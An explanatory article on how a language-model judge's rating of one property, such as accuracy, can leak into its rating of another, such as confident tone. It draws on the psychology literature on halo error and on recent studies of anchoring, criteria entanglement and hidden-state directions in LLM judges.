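# Proxy contamination in evaluation: when a model's rating of one property leaks into its rating of another, and how to detect it

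## What does it mean for one rating to leak into another?

Proxy contamination is a measurement error in which a rating meant to reflect one property of a text also reflects another. Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate two answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" for factual accuracy from 1 to 10. One answer is "I think it's Sydney", and the other is "It is beyond dispute that the capital is Sydney". Both make the same false claim, since the capital is Canberra. If the model gives the hesitant answer a 2 and the emphatic one a 4, and this pattern holds over repeated runs and many such pairs, the two extra points come from tone rather than accuracy.

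A model used this way is called a judge. It receives an item and a criterion, and returns a rating. The item here is an answer, but it could also be a summary or an essay. Accuracy is the target property, because the researcher asked the judge to rate it. Confidence of tone is the contaminating property, because changing it changes the rating even when accuracy stays the same. The leakage is the size of that change in the rating.

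The Sydney case is invented, but experimenters deliberately build pairs like it. The prompts in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) have a model rewrite a wrong answer as an authoritative statement, using words like "unquestionably", without changing the core claim. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark of answers that express certainty or doubt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compared two answers, and making one more assertive shifted the verdict probabilities by 0.04 to 0.11 under the baseline prompt. A preference between two answers isn't a rating of accuracy, so this is evidence about a case closely related to the Sydney one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, among them assertiveness and length, and reported severe bias in most of the judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several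 generations old.

"Proxy contamination" is not an established term. Papers on the subject use the terms "halo", "criteria confusion", "criteria entanglement" and "poor discriminant validity". Proxy contamination differs from benchmark contamination, in which a model has already seen the test material during training. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which audits twelve models as essay graders, uses "contamination" in the benchmark sense.

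### Correlation, regression and reliability

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. At 1 they move in exact proportion, at 0 there is no straight-line relation between them, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. The correlation of accuracy with confidence is the same as that of confidence with accuracy, so a value of 0.6 isn't enough to determine which affects the other, or whether either does.

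A regression coefficient is the change in one quantity that goes with a one-unit change in another. When a regression has several predictors, each coefficient gives the change that goes with its own predictor while the others stay fixed, which makes regression useful for studying leakage. To make coefficients comparable, researchers standardise each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. An answer with a standardised accuracy of 1 is one standard deviation more accurate than average.

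Reliability is the share of the variance (the standard deviation squared) in a set of ratings that is not random error. Random error weakens the observed correlation between two sets of ratings. The observed correlation equals the error-free correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if the error-free correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation is about 0.45.

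A judge's ratings can be highly reliable and still leak into one another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) ties reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. Leakage is systematic. For example, a judge that adds two points for emphatic wording every time is perfectly repeatable. Sunkavalli notes that averaging repeated calls to a judge makes its score more stable but no more accurate.

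Two parts of validity matter here. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same property, and discriminant validity is separation between measures of different properties. Chehbouni and colleagues describe early work on model judges as relying on convergent validity. Researchers compared the judge's scores with human ratings and reported the correlation. A human rating used this way is a reference rating, which stands in for the true value of the property. An objective measure can also serve as the reference. Discriminant validity got less attention, although judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

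### Halo in ratings of people

Psychologists found the same problem in human raters about a century ago. Thorndike (1920) examined separate ratings of physique, intelligence, leadership, character and other qualities for army officers and aviation cadets. In one rater's marks for 137 cadets, as reported in the early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. It seems odd that physique should track intelligence nearly as closely as leadership does. For three further raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike judged the correlations "too high and too even".

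The case of flying is more telling because Thorndike could cite outside evidence that flying skill is highly specialised. Yet across eight raters, ratings of flying ability and general ability for officer work had an average correlation of 0.67. He called this effect a halo. The textbook's explanation is that raters tend to rate a man high on every favourable quality if they like him and low on all of them if they dislike him.

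This argument is incomplete, because "too high" implies a comparison with the correlation among the men themselves, and some of the 0.58 between intelligence and leadership may well be real. Walter Bingham wrote of valid and invalid halo in 1939. The usual reference is W. H. Cooper's review *Ubiquitous Halo* (1981), which distinguishes true halo, the correlation that exists among the people regardless of anyone's opinion of them, from illusory halo, the part that the rater adds. For texts, the counterpart of true halo is the true correlation between two properties, meaning their correlation in the items themselves.

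The correlation among ratings may only weakly reflect true halo, the actual correlation among the properties being rated. In the 1988 experiment *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people watched sets of videotapes that differed widely in true halo and rated them either immediately or after a delay. True halo had only a small effect on the correlations among their ratings, and only extreme differences between the tapes produced a reliable one. In the 1993 review *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy and colleagues found the true and illusory parts of halo so hard to separate that they proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. According to *Halo Effects in Marketing Research*, marketing researchers studying consumers' product ratings disagreed even about whether a halo effect exists.

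Leakage is much easier to identify when there is an outside measure of the target property. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, describes work by Talamas and colleagues in which raters saw photographs of university students' faces. Ratings of attractiveness correlated highly with the academic performance that raters expected, but not with the students' actual performance. The pilot study also cites a warning from Murphy and colleagues that an overall impression sometimes predicts the specific quality well, and that removing its influence then does more harm than good.

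Work on model judges still draws on this literature. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Thorndike and Cooper in support of separate scoring, where the judge gives each rating in its own call, over joint scoring, where one call returns all the ratings. Sunkavalli uses Cooper's distinction to define halo as only the correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what the true structure of ability explains.

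### Four reasons why two ratings correlate

Suppose a judge rates 500 answers for accuracy and again for confidence of tone, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.6. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) describes five mechanisms that could produce such a correlation. Its examples concern judgments of people, but Leising and colleagues hold that the analysis applies wherever raters judge in natural language. For a single judge rating texts, the five mechanisms can be regrouped into four reasons for the correlation.

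**The properties are correlated in the items being rated.** Brain trauma can cause both headache and dizziness, so honest reports of the two symptoms will correlate. A writer who knows a subject tends to get the facts right and to write without hedging. One property can also cause the other, as when a person loses jobs because they get into fights. If a judge's ratings didn't correlate in these cases, the judge would be missing a real correlation between the properties.

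**The definitions overlap.** Ratings of someone's punctuality and reliability may both depend on how many minutes late they turn up. Reliability is broader (it also covers returning what one borrows), so the correlation isn't perfect. Leising and colleagues express the overlap as the product of the weights that the shared information has in each judgment. In an invented example, minutes of lateness have a weight of 0.8 in one judgment and 0.5 in the other. If nothing else connects the two judgments, they correlate at 0.4.

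Accuracy and confidence overlap. Changing "this drug may cause headaches" to "this drug always causes headaches" makes the sentence more confident, but it also changes the claim, so a lower accuracy rating would be correct. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that judges notice when a claim becomes broader but largely miss when it is stated with more certainty. Anyone studying leakage from tone therefore has to decide first how much of "confidence" is tone and how much is content. Rubrics often leave such questions open. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how three papers presented the fluency criterion from SummEval, a benchmark of rated summaries, to model judges. Only one used the benchmark's definition, and one gave no definition.

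**A third feature can affect both ratings.** The most commonly suspected one is length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites findings that judges favour longer answers, and do so more than humans. If a judge gives longer answers extra marks for both accuracy and confidence, the two ratings correlate even though neither property has influenced the rating of the other. Length is leaking into each rating separately, so changing the tone at constant length would leave the accuracy rating unchanged. But length and tone tend to change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. One of the paper's examples of length bias pairs a short, correct comparison of two decimals with a longer, wrong one: "As we all know, in mathematics, 3.11 is greater than 3.8". The extra words also make the wrong answer sound more confident.

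**One property leaks into the other's rating.** In an example from Leising and colleagues, facial symmetry makes a person attractive, attractiveness makes the rater more favourable, and this raises the rating of the person's intelligence. The Sydney answers have the same structure, with emphatic wording in place of facial symmetry. The mechanism that produces the effect inside a model is a separate question.

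Only leakage and the influence of a third feature are faults of the judge. A true correlation comes from the items, and an overlap in meaning from the rubric. All four can operate at once, and you can't tell from a correlation of 0.6 how much each contributed.

The remaining mechanism on Leising and colleagues' list is response style, such as a preference for high numbers whatever the question. Response style varies between raters, so it adds nothing to the correlation when one judge with fixed habits rates every item, but it raises the correlation when a researcher pools scores from several judges. The twelve judges in Sunkavalli's audit differed in average severity by as much as 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1000, and pooling scores from judges that far apart would make any two criteria appear correlated.

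### Leakage as a coefficient

Let A be the true accuracy of an item and B its confidence of tone, both standardised, and let J be the judge's rating of accuracy. Then

J = aA + bB + e

where a is the change in the rating when accuracy rises by one standard deviation and tone stays fixed, b is the change when tone rises by one standard deviation and accuracy stays fixed, and e is random error unrelated to either. Leakage is b. A judge with b = 0 has no leakage from tone, however closely accuracy and tone go together in the items.

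The equation makes two simplifications. First, it assumes that tone adds the same amount to a rating whatever the answer's accuracy. If emphatic wording raised the ratings of wrong answers more than those of right ones, the equation would need a term for the product of A and B. The average effect of tone would then be its main effect, and the change in that effect across levels of accuracy would be the interaction. Second, the equation omits length. If longer answers also sound more confident, the estimate of b will include part of any effect length has on the rating.

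Two invented judges make the definition concrete. Both rate the same set of answers, in which accuracy and confidence correlate at 0.6:

- the leaky judge: J = 0.6A + 0.3B + e
- the clean judge: J = 0.78A + e

In each case the random error is scaled so that the ratings have a variance of 1. The leaky judge's correlation with true accuracy is 0.6 + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.78, the same as the clean judge's. The 0.6 is accuracy's direct effect on the rating. The other 0.18 comes through tone, because the judge gives higher ratings to confident answers, and accurate answers in this set tend to be confident.

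| | Leaky judge | Clean judge |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of accuracy (a) | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Leakage from confidence (b) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Correlation with true accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with confidence | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Reliability | 0.67 | 0.61 |

A researcher who checks the two judges only for agreement with the truth therefore cannot tell them apart, even with perfect knowledge of the truth. The leaky judge even scores higher on reliability, because its response to tone is consistent and counts as signal. The clean judge's ratings correlate at 0.47 with confidence despite zero leakage, entirely because of the true correlation. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reaches a similar conclusion about agreement from real data. Across five public sets of labels, a procedure that used only the surface form of the texts reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, so a judge can reach a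 fair amount of agreement while attending to little else.

The two judges differ on answers where accuracy and confidence diverge. Suppose one answer is a standard deviation below average in accuracy and 1.5 above average in confidence, while another is average in accuracy and one standard deviation below average in confidence. Ignoring random error, the clean judge rates them −0.78 and 0, which ranks them correctly. The leaky judge rates them −0.15 and −0.30, which puts the less accurate answer first. Such pairs are uncommon when the two properties correlate at 0.6, so these mistakes barely reduce overall agreement with true accuracy. They are far more common in an orthogonal item set, where accuracy and confidence are uncorrelated. There the leaky judge's correlation with true accuracy drops to 0.68, while the clean judge's stays at 0.78.

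## Why does a judge's rating of one property respond to another?

The coefficient b measures the size of the leakage but doesn't identify its cause. A leakage of 0.3 from tone into accuracy could arise because the judge bases all its ratings on one overall evaluation, because the prompt already contains a score for tone, or because the rubric describes the two criteria in overlapping terms. The right fix depends on the cause, since removing an earlier score from the prompt won't correct an overlapping rubric.

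### Three models of halo in human raters

The psychologists Sebastiano Fisicaro and Charles Lance set out three causal models of halo in 1990. In the general-impression model, the rater's overall evaluation pulls every specific rating toward it. In the salient-dimension model, the rater's opinion of one conspicuous attribute influences the ratings of all the others. In the inadequate-discrimination model, the rater doesn't distinguish between similar attributes, so evidence about one counts toward another.

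An invented example shows how the models' predictions differ. A judge rates summaries for fluency, coherence, accuracy and relevance, and an editor can raise any one of these properties by a standard deviation without changing the others. Suppose fluency is the salient attribute in the salient-dimension model, and the judge confuses fluency with coherence in the inadequate-discrimination model.

| Model | Editor raises only fluency | Editor raises only accuracy |
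|---|---|---|
| General impression | Coherence, accuracy and relevance ratings each rise by 0.2 | Fluency, coherence and relevance ratings each rise by 0.2 |
| Salient dimension | Coherence, accuracy and relevance ratings each rise by 0.2 | No other rating changes |
| Inadequate discrimination | Only the coherence rating rises, by 0.2 | No other rating changes |

When the effect comes through the general impression, the 0.2 is 0.5 × 0.4. Improving any property by one unit raises the impression by 0.5, and each one-unit rise in the impression adds 0.4 to each rating.

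The models also predict different patterns in the scores alone, at least when the four properties are uncorrelated across the summaries. Under the salient-dimension model, the accuracy and relevance ratings correlate only because both follow the fluency rating, so their correlation disappears among summaries with the same fluency rating. Under the general-impression model, some of the correlation remains, because the fluency rating only roughly reflects the general impression. Under inadequate discrimination, the ratings form clusters, with fluency and coherence ratings correlated with each other but not with accuracy ratings.

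In human raters, the best-supported explanation is that a general impression influences the ratings of specific properties. Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, found that the models could be told apart and that this general-impression model was the most defensible. They also suspected that the type of halo might depend on the context, and Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994) followed this up in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models* by trying to manipulate the rating context. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, described the general-impression model as still the prevailing one. They found no relationship between true halo and the effect of raters' general impressions on specific ratings, which is consistent with that model.

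*Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* disputes parts of the traditional account as wrong or problematic, including the claim that a general evaluation influences specific judgments. *Is halo error a property of the rater* examines whether some people are more prone to halo than others. Halo was moderately stable when the people rated and the segments of their performance stayed the same, but its stability was very low in a field study of teacher ratings, where the teacher, the role or the semester changed. Halo therefore seems to depend partly on the rating situation. If that holds for language models too, an estimate of leakage made with one prompt and set of items may not apply to the same judge with a different prompt or items.

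Each of the three models has a plausible counterpart in a language model. A general impression would be a single internal estimate of quality that influences the rating of every criterion. A salient dimension could be a score that the judge has already written, or a conspicuous feature such as length. Inadequate discrimination would mean that the judge does nearly the same computation whether the prompt says "fluency" or "coherence". These counterparts are conjecture. The experiments below test related effects, but none tests the three models against each other in a language model.

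### Scores already in the context

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. In joint scoring, the judge's coherence rating is therefore part of the input for its fluency rating. The earlier rating can act as an anchor, which is psychologists' term for a value that pulls later estimates toward it even when it carries no information.

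*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) looked for this effect in GPT-4 using SummEval, a dataset of summaries that experts rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. GPT-4 gave all four ratings in one output. When an earlier rating was above 5 out of 10, later ratings were substantially higher on average. This pattern alone is weak evidence of the effect, because a true correlation between the properties would also produce it.

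The paper's other test, which changed the order of the criteria, gives stronger evidence of leakage. When coherence came first, GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.400 with the experts' ratings. When it came second, third and fourth, the correlations were 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368. The summaries were the same each time, so a true correlation between the properties cannot explain the decline. But the decline is small and uneven, and lower agreement doesn't show that the earlier scores caused it. The judge was a GPT-4 version from June 2023, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest.

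Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, have stronger evidence that a score in the prompt changes a rating, because they chose the scores at random. They wrote 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, and had GPT-5.2 produce one answer of moderate to good quality for each. Eight models then rated these fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance, under three conditions:

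- The baseline prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- The revision prompt added a note that the answer was a revision.
- The prior-score prompt added the revision note, an attempt number and a score from an earlier evaluation, drawn at random from 0 to just under 4.

Four temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is) and 100 calls per combination brought the total to 192,000 attempted evaluations, of which 185,271 gave a usable score. The table compares the prior-score prompt with the baseline.

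| Judge | Change in mean rating | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
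| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, though two only just. Llama 3.2 3B's scores moved most relative to their spread, by 0.71 standard deviations. Within the Llama family, larger models were not consistently less affected. The shift also varied by task type, averaging −0.34 for factual questions and only −0.05 for code review. All eight judges are older than the current generation of models.

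It is less clear that the prior score itself shifts the rating. GPT-4.1's mean rating of one creative-writing answer fell from 5.00 at baseline to 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score. But the probabilities of the possible score digits were almost the same for a prior score of 1.0 as for one of 3.9. If the judge were anchoring on the number, 1.0 should have lowered the rating more, so it may have been responding to being told that an earlier attempt had failed. On a summarisation answer, however, GPT-4.1's rating rose by 0.27 for each extra point of prior score. Kapetanovic and colleagues accept that their design can't isolate the effect of the score, because the prior-score prompt also contains an attempt number. Separating the two would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in it. Every prior score was also below the acceptance threshold, so the experiment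 couldn't show whether a high score inflates ratings.

Their experiment with labels is better evidence that the content of an earlier verdict matters. It used 441 messages from a compliance system, each with a human label from three classes. For the 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels and showed it to GPT-4.1 as the earlier verdict. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, while agreement with the chosen wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. The two changes are nearly equal, so almost all of the net increase in errors came from GPT-4.1 choosing the label it was shown. For the 222 messages that the classifier had labelled wrongly, showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's label cut its rate of correction from 21.6% to 11.3%.

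Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. On one summarisation answer, the prior-score prompt lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43. Asking for step-by-step analysis of each criterion increased the drop to 0.63, and a warning to disregard the metadata left it at 0.46. The warning did stop the rating from depending on the size of the prior score, so checking only for that dependence could make the warning look successful. On the 219 messages, the same warning brought the average loss of accuracy to zero, though 7 of the 163 messages that GPT-4.1 had labelled correctly without the metadata still got the wrong label when it was shown.

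Randomised evidence therefore supports the claim that information about an earlier evaluation changes a rating. It supports leakage between criteria less strongly, because Kapetanovic and colleagues gave the judge an earlier score for the whole answer, whereas in joint scoring the earlier score is the judge's own rating of a different property. For that case, the evidence here is the modest order effect in GPT-4. Scoring each property separately would stop earlier ratings from influencing later ones, but it would not prevent leakage that arises in other ways.

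### How much the criterion steers the rating

Leakage can also occur when the judge rates each property in a separate call, if the criterion named in the prompt has little influence on the score. When a judge gives an answer roughly the same score for fluency as for relevance, both scores are closer to ratings of general quality, and anything that affects general quality leaks into both.

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, measured how much the instructions contribute. They took eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria and scored the texts at four levels of instruction. At the lowest level there was no prompt for a rating at all, only the text's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

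perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all earlier text))

where N is the number of tokens. Predictable text has low perplexity. The next level asked for a rating of "quality" without naming a criterion. Another named the criterion, and the fullest prompt also defined it and described what each score meant.

GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.414 when the prompt asked only about quality, 0.468 when it named the criterion and 0.469 with the full rubric, so the definition and score descriptions added 0.001. Llama 3 70B gained somewhat more, rising from 0.299 to 0.349 and then 0.367. For Mistral, a smaller model, perplexity correlated better with the human ratings (0.324) than any prompt did (0.311 at best). Perplexity did particularly well on criteria about the text itself, such as fluency, where its correlation was 0.430 and prompts reached about 0.31 however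 detailed they were.

These results fit the idea of a general impression, but they don't establish it. Human ratings of fluency, coherence and relevance usually correlate, whether because the properties themselves are correlated or because of halo in the human raters. A score for overall quality will then agree fairly well with each of them, so naming the criterion in the prompt could help little even if the judge does separate the criteria. The averages also hide cases where the criterion mattered a great deal. On harmlessness, the correlation rose from 0.486 with the generic prompt to 0.749 with the criterion's name and 0.928 with the full rubric. On a collection of reasoning problems, it rose from 0.294 to 0.392.

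Removing the evidence that a criterion requires gives a more direct sign. Relevance in SummEval means that the summary selects the important content of an article, so nobody can judge it properly without the article. When *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* left the article out of the prompt, GPT-3.5's correlation with expert ratings of relevance dropped from 0.330 to 0.183. The remaining correlation must have come from features of the summary that correlate with relevance. A judge can therefore produce a passable relevance rating from other properties, though it may not rely on them as heavily when it has the article.

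Perplexity may be one of those properties. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, and those it rated 5 averaged 5.34. The averages for summaries given those ratings by the experts were much closer, at 6.80 and 6.36. The summaries GPT-4 rated highest for consistency, fluency and relevance also had lower average perplexity than those the experts rated highest. Predictability could therefore influence all four ratings, as length can. But the paper compared existing summaries without altering their perplexity, so something else about the predictable summaries could explain the pattern.

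Correlational evidence from 2023 and 2024 models supports weak steering, which varies a good deal between criteria. The further claim that a single internal impression replaces the criterion is conjecture.

### Rubrics with overlapping criteria

A rubric can encourage leakage. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced ComplexEval, a benchmark for biases that arise when judges work with reference answers, rubrics and background material. One of its five biases is criteria entanglement, which they define as the tendency of a judge with several criteria to "assign similar scores across dimensions". They identify this with the halo effect and attribute it partly to overlap between the dimensions.

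To induce it, they had another model edit a text to improve only one dimension. For role-play dialogues, the rubric has four dimensions: storyline quality, storyline consistency, human-likeness and fidelity to the characters. They told the editor to improve storyline quality by smoothing the progression and reducing repetition and contradictions. The editor had to avoid any change that would affect the other three dimensions and keep more than 90% of the wording. Judges scored the dialogue before and after. An edit succeeded if the score rose by at least 10 points for role-play, or by at least 0.5 for creative writing, which has its own rubric and scale.

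The table gives the share of successes, next to the benchmark's baseline rate for unedited texts.

| Judge | Creative writing: baseline | Creative writing: edited | Role-play: baseline | Role-play: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15% | 29% | 15% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 22% | 4% | 15% |
| QwQ 32B | 19% | 38% | 15% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 34% | 13% | 21% |

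In creative writing, the edits raised the rate by 14 to 26 percentage points. In role-play, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o mini's rate fell below its baseline. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker effect in role-play to a scheme that scores each dimension independently and deducts points for specific flaws. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, had higher rates than the others on the edited texts in both domains.

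But these rates don't measure entanglement as Li and colleagues define it, because the success formula compares one score before the edit with one score after it and doesn't separate the improved dimension from the three protected ones. The editor was supposed to improve the storyline, and a judge with no leakage should reward that. If the storyline score rose from 60 to 72 and the other three scores stayed the same, there would be no entanglement, but a score that included storyline quality could still pass the threshold. A measure of leakage would count only rises in the protected dimensions, and would also need a check that the editor hadn't changed them.

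The role-play rubric shows why we need to distinguish overlap from leakage. It lists reactions that contrast with the reference dialogue as flaws in character fidelity, and the judge must also count them under storyline consistency. A judge that lowers both scores for one misplaced outburst is following the rubric, so the two scores should correlate, as with punctuality and reliability.

Li and colleagues also found that when a judge scored every dimension of a role-play dialogue at once, the number of flaws it listed levelled off at about 15, even as the true number rose to 20. A judge that misses the evidence for one criterion might base that score on its scores for the others, which would be a form of inadequate discrimination. That link is speculative. A multi-part rubric could plausibly make scores more alike than the texts warrant, but ComplexEval's success rates don't show that it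 does.

### A direction in the hidden state

The experiments described so far changed the prompt or the text and measured the effect on the score. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked at what changes inside the judge. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. Each hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the difference between two such points has a direction.

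They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added cues that did not change the factual content. Some cues were labels around an unchanged answer, such as a note that GPT-2 had written it or that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. Others reworded the answer to make it longer or change its tone. Seven judges gave each answer one score from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B, while favourable cues had a much smaller effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, unfavourable reviews lowered the score by 1.56 points on average. The unfavourable change of tone, which is the closest of the seven cues to the Sydney example, lowered it by only 0.07.

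To find a direction for a cue, Xu and colleagues took pairs of the same answer with and without it, kept the pairs in which the score had shifted beyond a two-point threshold, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. A typical difference across these pairs gives a vector v. They then intervened on a single layer while the judge was at work:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original hidden state, h′ the altered one and α the strength of the intervention. With a positive α and a clean answer, the judge's scores fell as if the cue were present. With a negative α and an answer that carried the cue, they returned close to their original level. The text of the answer stayed the same throughout.

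Two controls show that the effect depends on which vector is used. A random vector of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect on the distribution of scores. The vector for a different cue had an effect 2 to 2.5 times smaller than the matching one, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than the random one. So the vectors for different cues are distinct but share a component. Because Xu and colleagues built the vectors from pairs with large score changes, part of that component could be whatever normally goes with a low score, regardless of the cue.

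The directions also helped predict errors. A simple linear model could use a judge's hidden state to distinguish answers that would lose at least a point from answers that would keep a fair score. On three benchmarks not used to fit it, the linear model correctly ranked a random pair of such answers 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that saw only the text.

Xu and colleagues claim only that moving the hidden state along this direction is sufficient to change the score. They don't claim that a cue normally affects the score through this direction. Testing that would require a different experiment, such as blocking the direction and checking whether the cue loses its effect.

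The study supports one specific kind of leakage, in which a surface cue affects a rating through an identifiable change in the judge's hidden state, and editing that state can add or remove much of the effect. It doesn't address leakage between two rated properties, because the judges gave only a single overall score. To test whether fluency leaks into accuracy ratings, researchers could ask the same judge to rate each property in a separate call, find the direction in which better fluency moves the hidden state, and steer along it during the accuracy call. If the accuracy rating rose while the text stayed fixed, and ratings of relevance and coherence rose with it, that would favour a general impression or fluency as a salient dimension. If only coherence rose, the judge would more likely be failing to discriminate between fluency and coherence.

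## What do the judge's scores reveal without human ratings?

When a judge rates 500 summaries for fluency, coherence, accuracy and relevance, its scores form a table with one row per summary and one column per criterion. Analysing this table is the easiest way to look for leakage because it requires no human raters or further calls to the model. If the accuracy scores rise and fall with the fluency scores, leakage may be the reason.

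### Four measures of halo

Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles on ratings of people and found four ways of measuring halo:

- The correlations between columns. Higher correlations count as more halo.
- Factor analysis or principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that account for the correlations. Fewer variables count as more halo.
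- The spread within a row, meaning the standard deviation of one person's ratings across the criteria. A smaller spread counts as more halo.
- The interaction between rater and person rated, which requires several raters. It is large when a rater scores particular people higher or lower across the board than the rater's severity and those people's average ratings would predict.

Principal component analysis adds little when the correlations are all similar. If k criteria all correlate at r, the largest component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance in the standardised ratings. For four criteria that correlate at 0.6, that is 70%.

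The measures can contradict one another. Here two invented judges rate the same four summaries for fluency, coherence and accuracy, in that order:

| Summary | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 6, 4 | 5, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 7, 5, 3 | 6, 5, 5 |
| 3 | 6, 4, 2 | 5, 6, 5 |
| 4 | 5, 3, 1 | 6, 6, 6 |

Halo can be measured by the correlation between a judge's columns or by the spread of its ratings for each summary, and the two can give opposite results. Judge P's columns correlate perfectly, which is the greatest possible halo by the first measure, but its ratings of each summary span four points. Judge Q shows halo only by the second measure, since its ratings of a summary are never more than a point apart but the correlations between its columns are exactly 0. The results differ because the spread depends on each column's average and the correlation doesn't. Judge P's consistently low accuracy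 ratings are enough to widen its spread.

The measures also disagree on real ratings. In *The halo effect*, Fox, Bizman and Herrmann asked 125 Israeli managers to rate one outstanding and one poor superior, colleague and subordinate on seven dimensions, and the four measures of halo gave different results. Fisicaro and Vance (1994), in *Comments on the Measurement of Halo*, discuss an argument by Pulakos, Schmitt and Ostroff that the correlation is the conceptually appropriate measure. The correlation is also a more natural measure of leakage, which concerns how a rating moves with another property, whatever the rating's average level. But Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found no agreed definition of halo and no systematic link between the definitions and the measures in use. A "halo score" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher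 calculated it.

### Why a high correlation proves nothing by itself

Two judges can produce identical tables of correlations even when one has no leakage and the other has a great deal. Suppose two hypothetical judges rate accuracy (A) and confidence of tone (B), both standardised, with no random error. The clean judge reports A and B exactly. It rates a set of answers in which the true correlation between A and B is 0.6, so its ratings also correlate at 0.6. The leaky judge reports B exactly, but its accuracy rating is 0.8A + 0.6B. It rates a set in which the true correlation is 0, but its ratings still correlate at 0.6.

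A low correlation between a judge's ratings doesn't rule out leakage either. Several studies of human raters found that ratings of different properties correlated less than the properties themselves did, which researchers called negative halo error. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalysed data from two of these studies and found support for the explanation that ordinary, positive halo can occur together with inaccurate rating. Suppose true accuracy (A) and true tone (B) each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.8. The accuracy rating is 0.5A + 0.2B plus random error, and the tone rating is 0.6B plus random error, with the errors scaled to give each rating a variance of 1. The ratings then correlate at only 0.36, even though tone is leaking into the accuracy rating. With the leakage removed and the variance kept at 1, they would correlate at 0.24.

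Random error also makes halo indices poor measures of improvement. Most of the articles that Saal and colleagues reviewed compared rating forms or other treatments, such as rater training, and a form that produced less halo could look better. Similarly, someone might revise a language model judge's prompt and check whether the correlations fall. But suppose the revision only makes the ratings noisier, lowering the reliability of both from 0.9 to 0.6. If the error-free correlation is 0.6, the observed one falls from 0.54 to 0.36, which looks like less halo even though the judge has become less reliable. Murphy and colleagues wanted a moratorium on this use of halo indices, and also pointed out that the consequences of halo errors are often unclear. A halo index also varies with what the raters see. In the laboratory part of *Is halo error a property of the rater*, its average stability coefficient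 was 0.20 when raters saw different behaviour and 0.18 when they also saw different people.

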